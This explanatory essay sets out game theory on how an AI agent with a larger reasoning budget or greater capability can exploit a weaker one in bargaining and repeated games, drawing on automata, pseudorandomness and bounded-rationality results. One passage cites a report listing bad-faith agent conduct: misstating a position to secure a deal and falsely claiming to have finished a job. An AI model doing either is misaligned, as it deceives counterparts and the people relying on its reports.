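# Asymmetric reasoning budgets and exploitation between AI agents

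## What does it mean for one agent to out-compute another?

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and people and firms have begun to let them bargain, buy and sell on their behalf. When two agents deal with each other, one may be able to use far more computation than the other. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and supplying it costs the seller $60. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their total gain, the surplus, is $40. The price determines how they split it. At $70 the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10, while at $95 the buyer gains $5 and the seller $35.

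An agent's reasoning budget is the computation it can use in one interaction, whether for thinking, checking claims or simulating its counterpart. Suppose the seller's agent has a hundred times the budget of the buyer's. This advantage could raise the price from $80 to $95, depending on what the extra computation can accomplish. Whether $95 is exploitative depends on what it is compared with.

### Games, equilibria and guarantees

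In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player chooses an action and each player's payoff depends on what all of them choose. One of the smallest examples is matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin, heads up or tails up, without seeing the other's. One player, the matcher, wins $1 from the other, the mismatcher, if the coins match and pays the mismatcher $1 if they differ.

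A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define action a as a best response to b if u(a, b) ≥ u(x, b) for every action x available to the player, where u is that player's payoff. In matching pennies, the matcher's best response to heads is heads, and the mismatcher's is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium if the players cannot randomize, because the loser would always have done better by choosing the other side of the coin.

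The game has an equilibrium once the players can use mixed strategies, which choose among actions with fixed probabilities. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars from heads and 1 − 2q dollars from tails. These are equal only at q = 1/2, and at any other q the matcher can profit by favouring one side. The same calculation applies to the mismatcher, so in equilibrium each player flips a fair coin and the average payoff is zero. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports that computer scientists generally believe no fast method finds one for every game.

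Flipping a fair coin also guarantees each player an expected payoff of zero, whatever the other player does. This is the player's security value in matching pennies, the expected payoff it can guarantee itself against any opponent. Even an opponent with unlimited computing power cannot do better against a fair coin, because truly random flips have no pattern to find. But if the mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher who notices and always shows heads wins an average of 20 cents a round.

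Commitment means fixing one's action in advance, so that the other player must respond to it. A mismatcher who openly commits to heads loses $1 every round. In the sale, by contrast, a seller who can commit to "$95 or no deal" leaves the buyer a choice between $5 and nothing, and the buyer's best response is to pay.

Commitment works so differently in these two cases because matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Such a game has a value, which *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines as a number v such that one player can guarantee receiving at least v and the other can guarantee paying at most v. The sale is a nonzero-sum game, which is how Nash (1950) treated bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem*. The buyer and seller have opposed interests over the price but a shared interest in reaching a deal, because they lose a combined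 $40 if they walk away. A skilled agent can also increase the surplus. If the seller's agent works out that faster delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller only $2, the surplus rises to $48, and the buyer may do better against this agent than against a less skilled one.

### What one side can have more of

People use "more computing power" to mean several different advantages. An agent's owner can buy some of them immediately but can hardly buy others at all.

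Thinking time per move is the easiest form of extra compute to buy. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to a setting on its Claude language models, describes five levels that influence how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model spends on a response. On several models, a developer can change the level in the middle of a conversation. A seller could therefore run its agent at a low level during small talk and raise the level for the message that sets the price. The setting is not a strict token budget, and at the top level the newest models run slower and cost more, often for only a small gain.

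Capability is different from thinking time, because training fixes what a model can do with the time it gets. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) attributes an agent's core intelligence largely to the underlying model and its training data, and its speed to the hardware it runs on. Longer thinking may not make up for a worse model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 at its lower settings often outperforms earlier models at their second-highest setting. Anthropic is judging its own products, and on tasks in general rather than bargaining, but its claim is reason enough to distinguish capability from thinking time. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) does so in its negotiation experiments, which separately vary a model's rating on the public leaderboard LMArena and its allowance of reasoning tokens.

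Training sets a model's capability, but a user can still pay for a more capable model. Anthropic, for example, lets people switch models at any point in a conversation. Sharp and colleagues describe the result as a "pay-to-perform" dynamic, though payment is not always enough, since Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to participants in a particular programme. The "stronger agent" in an encounter may thus be the one with the larger reasoning budget or the one with the greater capability. These can be different agents, as when a small model with an hour to think faces a more capable model with less time.

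An agent's memory depends partly on its design and partly on how much its user pays for. Theorists often represent a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as the game goes on. In matching pennies, two states are enough to alternate between heads and tails. An opponent with one state can only repeat the same move and wins half the rounds against this player, while an opponent that remembers the previous round wins them all. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic gives a maximum of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and charges for each token, so users pay for as much context as the task needs, up to that limit.

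An agent (the simulator) may also be able to simulate its counterpart (the simulated agent). With a copy of the buyer's agent, the seller's agent could ask the copy for $99, then $95, then $90, and open the real negotiation with the highest price it accepted. Each run takes computation, which the simulator can buy on demand, but a copy is harder to get. Two agents built on the same public model each have a near-copy of the other, but private instructions from its owner can change an agent's behaviour considerably.

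One agent may also be better able to verify what the other claims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists ways an agent might bargain in bad faith, including misstating its position to secure an agreement and falsely claiming to have finished a job. If the seller says its cost is $85, a buyer's agent with time to look up the prices of parts may doubt it. But checking requires records as well as computation. A larger computing budget doesn't give the buyer's agent access to records the seller keeps private, so a very capable reasoner can still be a poor verifier.

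A computational advantage is different from private information, although experiments easily mix the two. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a ten-round negotiation in which the advantage is information alone. The supplier knows the purchaser's upper limit and uses it to anchor the bargaining. A seller that has been told the buyer's $100 limit needs hardly any computation to profit from it. Computation matters where it can substitute for being told, as when a simulator discovers the same $100 limit by trial and error.

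### Three measures of exploitation

Exploitation here means using a counterpart's limits to gain at its expense. The word need not imply blame, though it often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a hole in the opponent's defence. Measuring exploitation between agents requires a baseline, and researchers use at least three.

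The least demanding baseline is the security value. Either party to the sale can walk away at no gain or loss, so the buyer's security value is zero, and a buyer that pays $105 ends up $5 below it. The buyer could have refused, so ending up below zero involves a mistake. It may have lost track of its limit or believed something false. For example, if the item is really worth $70 to the buyer, paying $80 loses it $10. Language models make such mistakes. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the lowest tier of models accepted deals worse for them than no deal about ten times as often as the upper tiers did.

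A second baseline is a fair share of the surplus, usually defined by the Nash bargaining solution. Nash set conditions for what two rational bargainers should expect to get. No other available outcome should be better for both. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the result. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. He proved that only one outcome meets these conditions, whatever units are used for each side's utility. It is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal. For the sale, the product is (100 − p)(p − 60), where p is the price. It is 5 × 35 = 175 at $95, 300 at $90, and reaches its maximum of 400 at $80. The fair price is therefore $80, with a gain of $20 each, provided that each side values every extra dollar equally.

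A buyer that pays $95 is $5 better off than with no deal, and the seller is $35 better off. By the fair-share measure, the buyer has still lost $15 to exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as mutually beneficial exploitation, in which the victim gains from the transaction but gains less than from a fair one. A Princeton thesis that shares its title with the work of Zhang and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), applies the measure in two of its three games by computing an exploitation index against the Nash bargaining solution.

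The Nash solution may not be fair. Suppose the seller badly needs its first few dollars, so that its satisfaction grows only with the square root of its gain. The Nash product then peaks at a price of about $73, and the seller gets less because it is needy. The solution also takes the starting point as given. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled must sell a phone at once to the only buyer around, and the burglary lowers the "fair" price. Using an equal split as the standard of fairness has problems too. Suppose a hiker in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves her life, which is worth $1 million to her. She keeps 99.9% of the surplus, but it would be strange to conclude that she exploited the water seller.

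These are serious objections to the Nash solution as an account of justice, but they matter less when it is used to measure unequal reasoning. Nash assumed bargainers who are "equal in bargaining skill", so if we replace one of them with a stronger agent and keep needs and starting points the same, the shift from $80 reflects the change of agent.

The third baseline is equilibrium play, which comes from the study of games such as poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines the exploitability of a strategy in a zero-sum game as the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. For the mismatcher who favours heads 60% of the time, this is 20 cents a round. The same mismatcher would lose nothing on average to an opponent who plays the equilibrium by flipping a fair coin, so the whole 20 cents comes from the opponent finding and exploiting the habit.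 But a matcher who always shows heads becomes predictable too, and if the mismatcher's habit was bait, a switch to tails costs the matcher $1 a round. *StratFormer* (2026) warns more generally that a best response to a mistaken model of the opponent can itself be highly exploitable.

In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium payoff equals the security value. In bargaining they differ, and the equilibrium depends on who may make offers. Suppose the buyer makes a single offer, which the seller can only accept or refuse. A seller that accepts any gain will take a cent over its $60 cost, so in equilibrium the buyer gets almost the whole $40 surplus. Now suppose the buyer's agent could have worked out the seller's cost from public figures, but instead believes the seller's claim that it is $74 and offers $75. The buyer gains $25, which is more than its Nash share but about $15 less than in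 equilibrium. If the seller makes the single offer instead, the equilibrium price is close to $100, so a buyer that pays $95 does better than in equilibrium.

| Price paid | Buyer's gain | Shortfall from security value | Shortfall from Nash share | Shortfall from equilibrium, buyer makes the only offer | Shortfall from equilibrium, seller makes the only offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | −$5 | $5 | $25 | $45 | $5 |
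| $95 | $5 | none | $15 | $35 | none |
| $75 | $25 | none | none | $15 | none |

The equilibrium measure therefore suits games with a computable equilibrium, which is why *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games of that kind. Free-form negotiations in ordinary language seldom have an agreed equilibrium to compare with. The fair-share measure needs less information, but it does require both reservation prices. An experimenter knows these prices because they assigned them, but an outsider watching a real sale between two agents sees only that the buyer paid $95.

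## How much more computing power does it take to exploit an opponent?

Detecting that a mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time takes almost no computation, but detecting subtler patterns takes more. Repeated zero-sum games are good for measuring how much extra computing power helps, because everything the stronger agent gains comes from the weaker one.

### Beating a machine with three states

Theorists model computationally limited players as finite automata. Each state of an automaton specifies a move, and a transition rule determines the next state, which can depend on the opponent's last move. In this model, the stronger agent is the one with more states. Halpern says the model is appealing because people play by simple rules of thumb, which small automata can often capture.

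Suppose the mismatcher is a three-state machine that repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, whatever the matcher does. A one-state matcher can win two rounds in three by always showing heads, earning an average of 33 cents a round. A three-state matcher can play the same cycle in step with the mismatcher and win every round.

The matcher can exploit the mismatcher wherever in the cycle the mismatcher starts. Suppose the matcher plays heads, heads, tails and goes back to the beginning after any loss. It can lose only by showing heads against tails. Tails ends the mismatcher's cycle, so both machines start the cycle together after that loss, and the matcher never loses again.

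More complicated automata can react to their opponent, but they also end up repeating themselves. Two automata have only finitely many pairs of states, so some pair must recur, and play then repeats in a loop. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, notes that the best reply to a known automaton earns the average payoff of the most profitable loop it can reach. In matching pennies, the matcher can always find a loop in which it wins every round.

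An unknown automaton is much harder to beat. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, describes a guess-and-check method for matching pennies. The matcher lists every automaton its opponent could be, assumes it faces the first, and plays the best reply. When it loses a round, it moves on to the next candidate. There are n²ⁿ⁺¹ × 2ⁿ automata with n states, or 17,496 with three states. Each loss rules out one candidate, so against a three-state opponent the matcher loses fewer than 17,496 rounds and then wins forever. But it may need n²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ states of its own, which is 52,488 against a three-state opponent and about 10²⁵ against a ten-state one.

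### Why a moderately larger machine gains nothing

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that no design can achieve the same result with, say, the square of its opponent's number of states when the machines are large and the weaker agent can choose its automaton at random. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the proof in 1993.

The theorem covers any two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses an automaton with n states and the other an automaton with Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n. Each can randomise once, when choosing, and neither sees the other's choice. The machines then play forever, and each player's payoff is its average per round. If

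ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows,

then the value of this long game converges to the value of a single round, which is zero in matching pennies. Every polynomial meets the condition, so a stronger agent with n² or even n¹⁰⁰ states gains nothing in the limit. Exponential growth does not meet it, since ln(2ⁿ)/n stays at about 0.69 however large n becomes.

In matching pennies, the weaker agent can defend itself by flipping a fair coin n times before the game and building an automaton that plays the results over and over. Even after a million rounds, all the information the stronger automaton retains about past play is contained in its current state, and it has only Q(n) possible states. Ben-Porath therefore considers how well the stronger automaton could do over one pass through the cycle, starting from each possible state.

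If we fix one of these states before the coins are flipped, the machine should win about half the rounds from that state, because each flip is independent of the ones before it. The chance of doing much better shrinks exponentially as the cycle gets longer. With a cycle of 100 flips, the chance of winning at least 75 rounds from a given state is about 1 in 3.5 million. Even if the machine has 10,000 states, the chance that any of them would do this well is at most about 1 in 350. With a cycle of 1,000 flips, the chance of winning at least 75% of rounds from a given state is below 1 in 10⁵⁰. The number of states the machine needs to have a reasonable chance of winning this often therefore grows exponentially with the length of the cycle.

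Ben-Porath also shows that guess-and-check works in any zero-sum game if the stronger automaton has at least n² × kⁿ × nⁿʰ states, where k and h are the numbers of moves available to the weaker and the stronger player. The weaker player then gets only what it could guarantee without randomising, as if it had to announce every move in advance. In matching pennies, this means losing $1 in almost every round. But in a game where some single move already guarantees the game's value, the weaker player loses nothing, however large its opponent, because it doesn't need to be unpredictable.

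Makarov later showed that the defence fails against a large enough automaton. Beating every n-state automaton in all but finitely many rounds of matching pennies takes at least about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n is enough. The lower limit holds because there are about 2ⁿ/n different cycles of n moves, and the winning automaton needs a separate loop of at least n states for each.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that the stronger agent already wins nearly every round with around 1.999ⁿ states, so its gain doesn't jump at this threshold. They did not determine how the gain rises at smaller exponential sizes. The stronger agent also needs time to learn. They cite a result that a large enough machine wins almost every round if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds, and a conjecture that even an unlimited machine gains nothing in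 the limit if the game is much shorter than that.

The theorem implies that an agent needs only as many states as its opponent to exploit a known pattern, but that doubling or squaring its number of states is wasteful if the opponent has drawn its pattern at random and kept it secret.

### Where automata mislead

A machine with 2¹⁰⁰ states needs only 100 bits of memory, about 13 characters of text, because b bits can be in 2ᵇ different states. An ordinary program can record its opponent's last 100 moves and play them back. This beats any opponent that repeats a cycle of 100 moves, and it takes little more memory than the list itself.

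Language models have this kind of memory. A context window of a million tokens can hold a record of a very long game, and an agent that can run code can search that record for repeats. A random cycle that would defeat any automaton of moderate size would therefore be a poor defence against such an agent. The theorem's exponential gap still holds, but it is a gap in the number of states, which grows exponentially with memory.

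Automaton models also leave out the computation an agent does to choose its moves. An automaton looks up its next move in a table that someone else designed, and neither the lookup nor the design counts as computation. Two agents with equal memory look the same in this model even if one of them can think for an hour before each move. Ben-Porath explicitly measures the complexity of a strategy, not of the process of selecting it. Language models use most of their reasoning budget on that selection.

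The long-run average is also a poor measure here because it ignores any finite number of losses. Guess-and-check may lose about 17,000 rounds against a three-state machine without lowering its long-run average. A negotiation that ends after ten messages is too short to learn in this way.

Some language-model agents drop the oldest text when their context fills up, which makes them closer to players who can recall only a fixed number of recent rounds. Ben-Porath mentions a similar theorem for such players, with the length of recall in place of the number of states. But he also points out that this kind of memory leaves out a lot. A player with limited recall eventually forgets whether its opponent cheated in the first round, which an automaton with three states can remember forever.

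### Hiding behind pseudorandom moves

Against an opponent with a good memory, the weaker agent needs a sequence of moves that doesn't repeat during the game. The safest choice is to flip a coin for every round. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that if a player's strategy for n rounds of matching pennies contains only (1 − ε)n bits of randomness, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least ε dollars a round on average. For example, a player with 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds would lose at least 10 cents a round on average.

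The mismatcher can solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell apart from coin flips. (A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial.) Suppose the mismatcher uses a secret 256-bit seed to play a million rounds. An unlimited opponent could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds against the first few hundred moves, discard those that don't fit, and predict nearly everything that follows. No real computer can try that many seeds. An efficient opponent can't find a shortcut either, because any program that predicted the moves noticeably better than chance could also be used to tell the sequence from coin flips.

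This protects the weaker agent far better than a random cycle does. The weaker agent needs only a little computation to make each move, but predicting its next move may take more computation than any opponent has. Even an opponent with a thousand or a million times the budget is hardly closer to predicting it.

The defence assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, just as multiplying two large primes seems much easier than recovering them from the product. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and Hubáček and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as the major open problem of cryptography.

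They also show what would happen without them. In a repeated zero-sum game that calls for randomising, an efficient opponent could exploit any efficient player whose random bits grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The opponent would try to learn the player's seed from the moves so far. The guaranteed gain may be small, however, because the proof needs the prediction to succeed in only one round. They leave open whether an efficient opponent could win a fixed amount per round, as one with unlimited computing power can.

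Even if one-way functions exist, a particular scheme believed to be secure may have a flaw. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation to find an attack that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. A weaker agent can lengthen its seed with little extra computation and make a brute-force search infeasible, but this doesn't help if the generator has a weakness that an agent with a larger reasoning budget can find.

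### When computing takes time

The models so far limit how much a player can compute but don't reduce its payoff for computing within that limit. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) instead shrinks payoffs as the players compute. After t steps, a player with discount rate δ keeps a fraction (1 − δ)ᵗ of its winnings. If δ is 0.001, the player keeps about 37% after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 10,000, so 1/δ serves as a rough reasoning budget. If two players discount payoffs equally per second but one has a computer a million times faster, that player's discount rate per step is about a million times lower.

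Their main example is the factoring game, in which Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. Before discounting, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In ordinary game theory Bob always wins, because every number has a factorisation and computation time doesn't affect payoffs. In the discounted game Bob is still the stronger agent because his discount rate is lower. If Alice's rate is ε, his is εᶜ for some c greater than 1. With ε at one in a million and c = 3, Alice can compute for about a million steps, and Bob for about 10¹⁸, before discounting substantially reduces their payoffs.

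Alice's best plan is to write down a random number with somewhat fewer binary digits than she has steps. For a number of n digits, Bob has roughly nᶜ steps before his winnings become negligible. If no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than a vanishing share of such numbers, there is an equilibrium in which Bob gives up at once and Alice gets 2. If a polynomial-time algorithm can factor nearly all of them and c is large enough, every equilibrium gives Bob 2 and Alice 1. Both results hold in the limit as the two discount rates approach zero.

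Alice can thus win although she is the weaker agent, because her move takes little computation and answering it would take Bob too much. Pseudorandom play works for the same reason. Bob does best by not reasoning at all. Even a budget far larger than Alice's helps him only if it is enough for this particular problem.

Even when factoring is hard, the game has another equilibrium in which Alice names the number 2 and Bob wins. Fortnow and Santhanam expect Alice to avoid it, since she moves first. Bob could also win by storing a table of the factors of every number Alice might name, because looking up an answer is fast. The table's size grows exponentially with the length of her numbers. As in Ben-Porath's game, an exponentially larger machine overcomes the defence.

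In a second game, the players compete directly on computation. Each writes down an integer, and the player with the larger integer wins 100. Without discounting, this game has no equilibrium, because either player could always have written a larger number. With discounting, every equilibrium leaves both players with nothing, however their discount rates compare, because the race uses up all their winnings.

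The result changes if one player is known to be much stronger. When the stronger player's discount rate is below the square of the weaker player's, there are equilibria in which the stronger player wins. Suppose the weaker player's budget is 1,000 steps and the stronger player's is over a million. The stronger player can write a number of 32,000 digits and still keep about 97% of the prize. If the weaker player wrote a longer number, its winnings would shrink to almost nothing. The weaker agent should stay out of such a contest or stop early, since any computing it does is wasted.

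Fortnow and Santhanam prove that if a game has a finite number of moves, as in a single round of matching pennies, every Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium with the same payoffs as the penalty for computing becomes small. In their model, then, a large computing budget matters most in games where the players can keep making the task bigger.

### When computing and randomising cost money

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives a more general model of how computation affects payoffs. Each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on both the programs' moves and their complexity, which can mean running time, memory or program length. The payoff can even depend on whether the player's program is faster than its opponent's.

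They begin with a one-player game in which the player sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If working it out costs more than $1, the player should decline, because a right answer earns only $1 more than declining. Guessing is worthwhile only if the player is about 99.9% sure.

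The same logic applies to the sale between the buyer's and seller's agents. Suppose another $1 of reasoning would give the buyer's agent a 30% chance of bringing the price down from $95 to $90. This is worth $1.50 on average, so the agent should pay for it. If the chance is only 10%, it should stop. But Halpern and Pass assume that players know what each program costs to run, and they leave out the cost of working out which program is best. A real agent seldom knows in advance whether its chance is 30% or 10%, and finding out takes reasoning too.

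Charging for computation can also leave a game without an equilibrium. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. A program that always makes the same move costs 1 to run, and a program that randomises costs 2. Whatever the opponent does, some single move earns at least as much on average as randomising. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, for example, always playing rock earns zero on average, the same as randomising. Since a fixed move is also cheaper to run, neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching. If both play rock, for instance, either would gain by switching to paper. No pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium, even if randomising costs only a thousandth of a cent more.

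Halpern and Pass show that equilibria exist again under natural conditions, such as when randomising is free. But an earlier version, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), points out that a program flipping fair coins cannot play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly one third each within a fixed time. It can flip two coins, assign three of the four results to the three moves, and try again on the fourth. After ten tries, the chance of still having no move is below one in a million. A fixed time limit therefore rules out an exact equilibrium, but the players can get close enough that neither has much to gain by changing strategy.

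An agent can save money by playing a fixed move instead of randomising, and it does no worse as long as its opponent randomises. But an opponent that notices the fixed move can win every round. Whether the saving is sensible depends on how closely the opponent is watching, and a stronger agent can watch more closely.

A player that randomises once, when choosing which program to use, avoids the computation needed to randomise at every move. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018), players randomise this way, and each receives its average payoff per round minus c times the number of states in its automaton. The paper compares an automaton to an employee whose training costs money. One firm trains salespeople, another trains buyers, and neither knows exactly how the other's staff will behave. In equilibrium, neither player can raise its net payoff by changing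 automata. A "bounded computational capacity" equilibrium payoff is the limit of the players' net payoffs as c falls to zero, provided that the total amount subtracted for their automata also approaches zero.

In repeated games between two players, any average payoffs that the game allows qualify, as long as each player gets more than its opponent could hold it down to with a fixed move. The automata that support such an outcome begin with a long run of punishing moves, which proves that they can punish. They then play a stretch of prearranged "babbling" before settling into the pattern that gives the intended payoffs.

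To save money, each player has its automaton reuse some of its babbling states in this last phase. An opponent could deviate at those states without being punished, so each player chooses at random which ones to reuse. Finding them would take a much larger automaton, which would cost more than the deviation could earn. Neither player therefore has a reason to buy a larger automaton, even if it could afford one, as long as the other has hidden its reused states well enough.

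Because so many outcomes qualify, the theorem doesn't predict which player will do better. Hernández and Solan also leave open whether a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium payoff of this kind. They note that if it can have several, the outcome will depend on the players' relative computing power even in zero-sum games.

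## Can being the weaker reasoner be an advantage?

In a zero-sum game, a limit on a player's reasoning is at best harmless to that player. But when the players also share an interest, as a buyer and a seller do in reaching a deal, the limit can help that player by changing what the other one does.

### The driver who cannot swerve

The standard example is Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) uses the payoffs below, written here in dollars with the first driver's payoff first.

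| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | $3, $3 | $1.50, $3.50 |
| First driver goes straight | $3.50, $1.50 | $1, $1 |

The payoffs are symmetric, and each driver's best response is the opposite of what the other does. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves half the time and earns $2.25 on average.

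Suppose the first driver's steering has jammed and the second driver can see this. The first driver will go straight whatever happens, so the second gets $1.50 if it swerves and $1 if they crash. It swerves, and the first driver gets $3.50. Even if the second driver is a much better reasoner, its reasoning only leads it to give way.

Littman and Stone tried this with simple learning programs. Their learner estimated what each action earned and usually chose the better one, but it acted at random 10% of the time to explore. Its opponent, a fixed strategy called Bully, went straight in every round. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged about $3.37. By then, the learner always gave way except when acting at random. Half of its random moves, or 5% of all rounds, would end in a crash, which explains the whole shortfall from $3.50. Two learners of the simplest kind averaged only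 about $2.45 against each other.

### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, found a similar advantage in games that two players repeat forever and in which each cares only about its long-run average payoff. The weaker player must use a finite automaton, while the stronger player can use any strategy. The automaton must be strongly connected, which means the opponent can move it from any state to any other, so no early move by the stronger player can do permanent damage.

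Under these assumptions, the stronger player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever automaton it faces. It experiments until it knows enough about the machine, then steers it into the most profitable loop. The experiments don't reduce its long-run average payoff. Fortnow and Whang (1994), in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that the connectedness condition rules out "vengeful" machines, which punish the opponent forever for an early move. If one machine did this to anyone who opened by cooperating and another to anyone who opened by defecting, no single strategy could be best against both.

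The weaker player can exploit the fact that the stronger player will always adapt. In Fortnow and Whang's version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate get $3 each and two who defect get $1 each. If only one defects, it gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns $1 more in the current round than cooperating.

Suppose the weaker player chooses a machine with three states:

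- In state A it cooperates. It moves to B if the opponent cooperates and to C if the opponent defects.
- In state B it defects. It moves to A if the opponent cooperates and otherwise stays in B.
- In state C it defects. It moves to B if the opponent cooperates and otherwise stays in C.

A stronger player that always cooperates gets $3 and nothing in alternate rounds, an average of $1.50. If it defects whenever the machine cooperates, it gets $4 but must then cooperate twice, earning nothing each time, to bring the machine back to A. That averages $1.33. If it always defects, it gets $1 per round. Its best response is therefore to always cooperate, which gives the weaker player $3 and $4 in alternate rounds, an average of $3.50.

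Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The stronger player gets $1.50, which is more than its security value of $1 but less than the $3 it would get under the Nash bargaining solution. The scheme works only because the stronger player is good at learning. An opponent that never worked out how the machine responds might defect forever, leaving both players with $1.

The assumption that the game is endless matters a lot here. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until its opponent plays one particular sequence of moves. A machine with 21 states can require a sequence of 20 moves, and there are over a million such sequences. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, some machine of this kind will keep defecting for the first million rounds. A weaker agent that wants concessions in a short negotiation therefore needs a rule that its counterpart can recognise quickly.

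The weaker player must also be a finite automaton. Fortnow and Whang prove that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma there is an efficient program against which no computable strategy comes within 99 cents a round of the best response, however long it has to learn. If the weaker player can be any program, the stronger player has no dominant strategy for it to exploit.

### How limits can produce cooperation

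Limits can also help both players. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times and both know this. No rounds follow round 100, so both defect in it. Cooperating in round 99 then can't earn any reward in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first. In equilibrium each player earns $100, although each could have earned $300.

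The argument fails if neither player can count to 100. Suppose both use a "grim trigger", a two-state machine that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round alone, which takes a machine with 100 states. A machine with 99 or fewer states that ever defects must do so by round 99, gaining $1 in that round but losing at least $2 in the next. Cooperating throughout is therefore an equilibrium if both players are limited to between 2 and 99 states.

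Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation can survive with much larger machines. His paper *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the theorem for a game of T rounds in which both machines have between T¹ᐟᵏ and Tᵏ states. For any whole number k, a long enough game has a mixed equilibrium whose average payoffs are within 1/k of those from full cooperation. With k = 10, the players can earn about $2.90 a round or more even if their machines have T¹⁰ states, far more than they need to count the rounds.

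The players achieve this by keeping each other's machines busy. Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the usual method as a pattern of play so complex that a machine needs all its power to follow it. For example, each player could open with a randomly chosen sequence of moves that the other must confirm. A machine that can handle every possible opening has no states left for counting. If it drops some openings to make room for a counter, it risks failing to confirm the sequence, in which case the other player defects for the rest of the game.

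Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis found in 1994 how large the machines must be before cooperation breaks down. Halpern reports that if both players have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states in a game of n rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. Neyman explains that some exponential size must have this effect because a large enough machine can carry out any strategy in the game, so the size limit no longer rules any out.

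Near-cooperation is possible below a smaller exponential threshold. In a sufficiently long game of n rounds, both players can average more than 3 − ε dollars a round if one of them has fewer than 2ᶜⁿ states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)). If ε is 0.3, c is about 0.019. This would allow about 600,000 states in a game of 1,000 rounds, provided that is long enough for the theorem to apply. Counting the rounds takes only 1,000 states. Since only one player has to be limited, a stronger agent can benefit from its partner's limit too.

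These theorems show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but constant defection remains one. Neyman also shows that with machines of moderate size, equilibria can come close to any feasible pair of average payoffs above the players' security values. This result doesn't determine which player gains more, as in Hernández and Solan's model.

These results also apply poorly to language models, because a machine with 2⁹⁹⁹ states needs only 999 bits of memory, and a transcript of 1,000 rounds easily exceeds that. Mor and Rosenschein also object that cooperation based on exhausting a machine's memory would collapse if noise disturbed the pattern.

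One model of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma limits the players' time. The game lasts N ticks of a clock, each comparison takes one tick, and a player that misses a tick earns nothing in it. A grim trigger needs one comparison per round, to check the other player's last move. Defecting only at the end requires another comparison, between a counter and N, which makes the player miss a move. Its opponent treats the missed move as a defection, so deviating doesn't raise the player's payoff. The result assumes that players learn N only at the start and can't have prepared a strategy for every possible N. The model fits agents that must reply by a tight deadline better than agents that can think for as long as they like.

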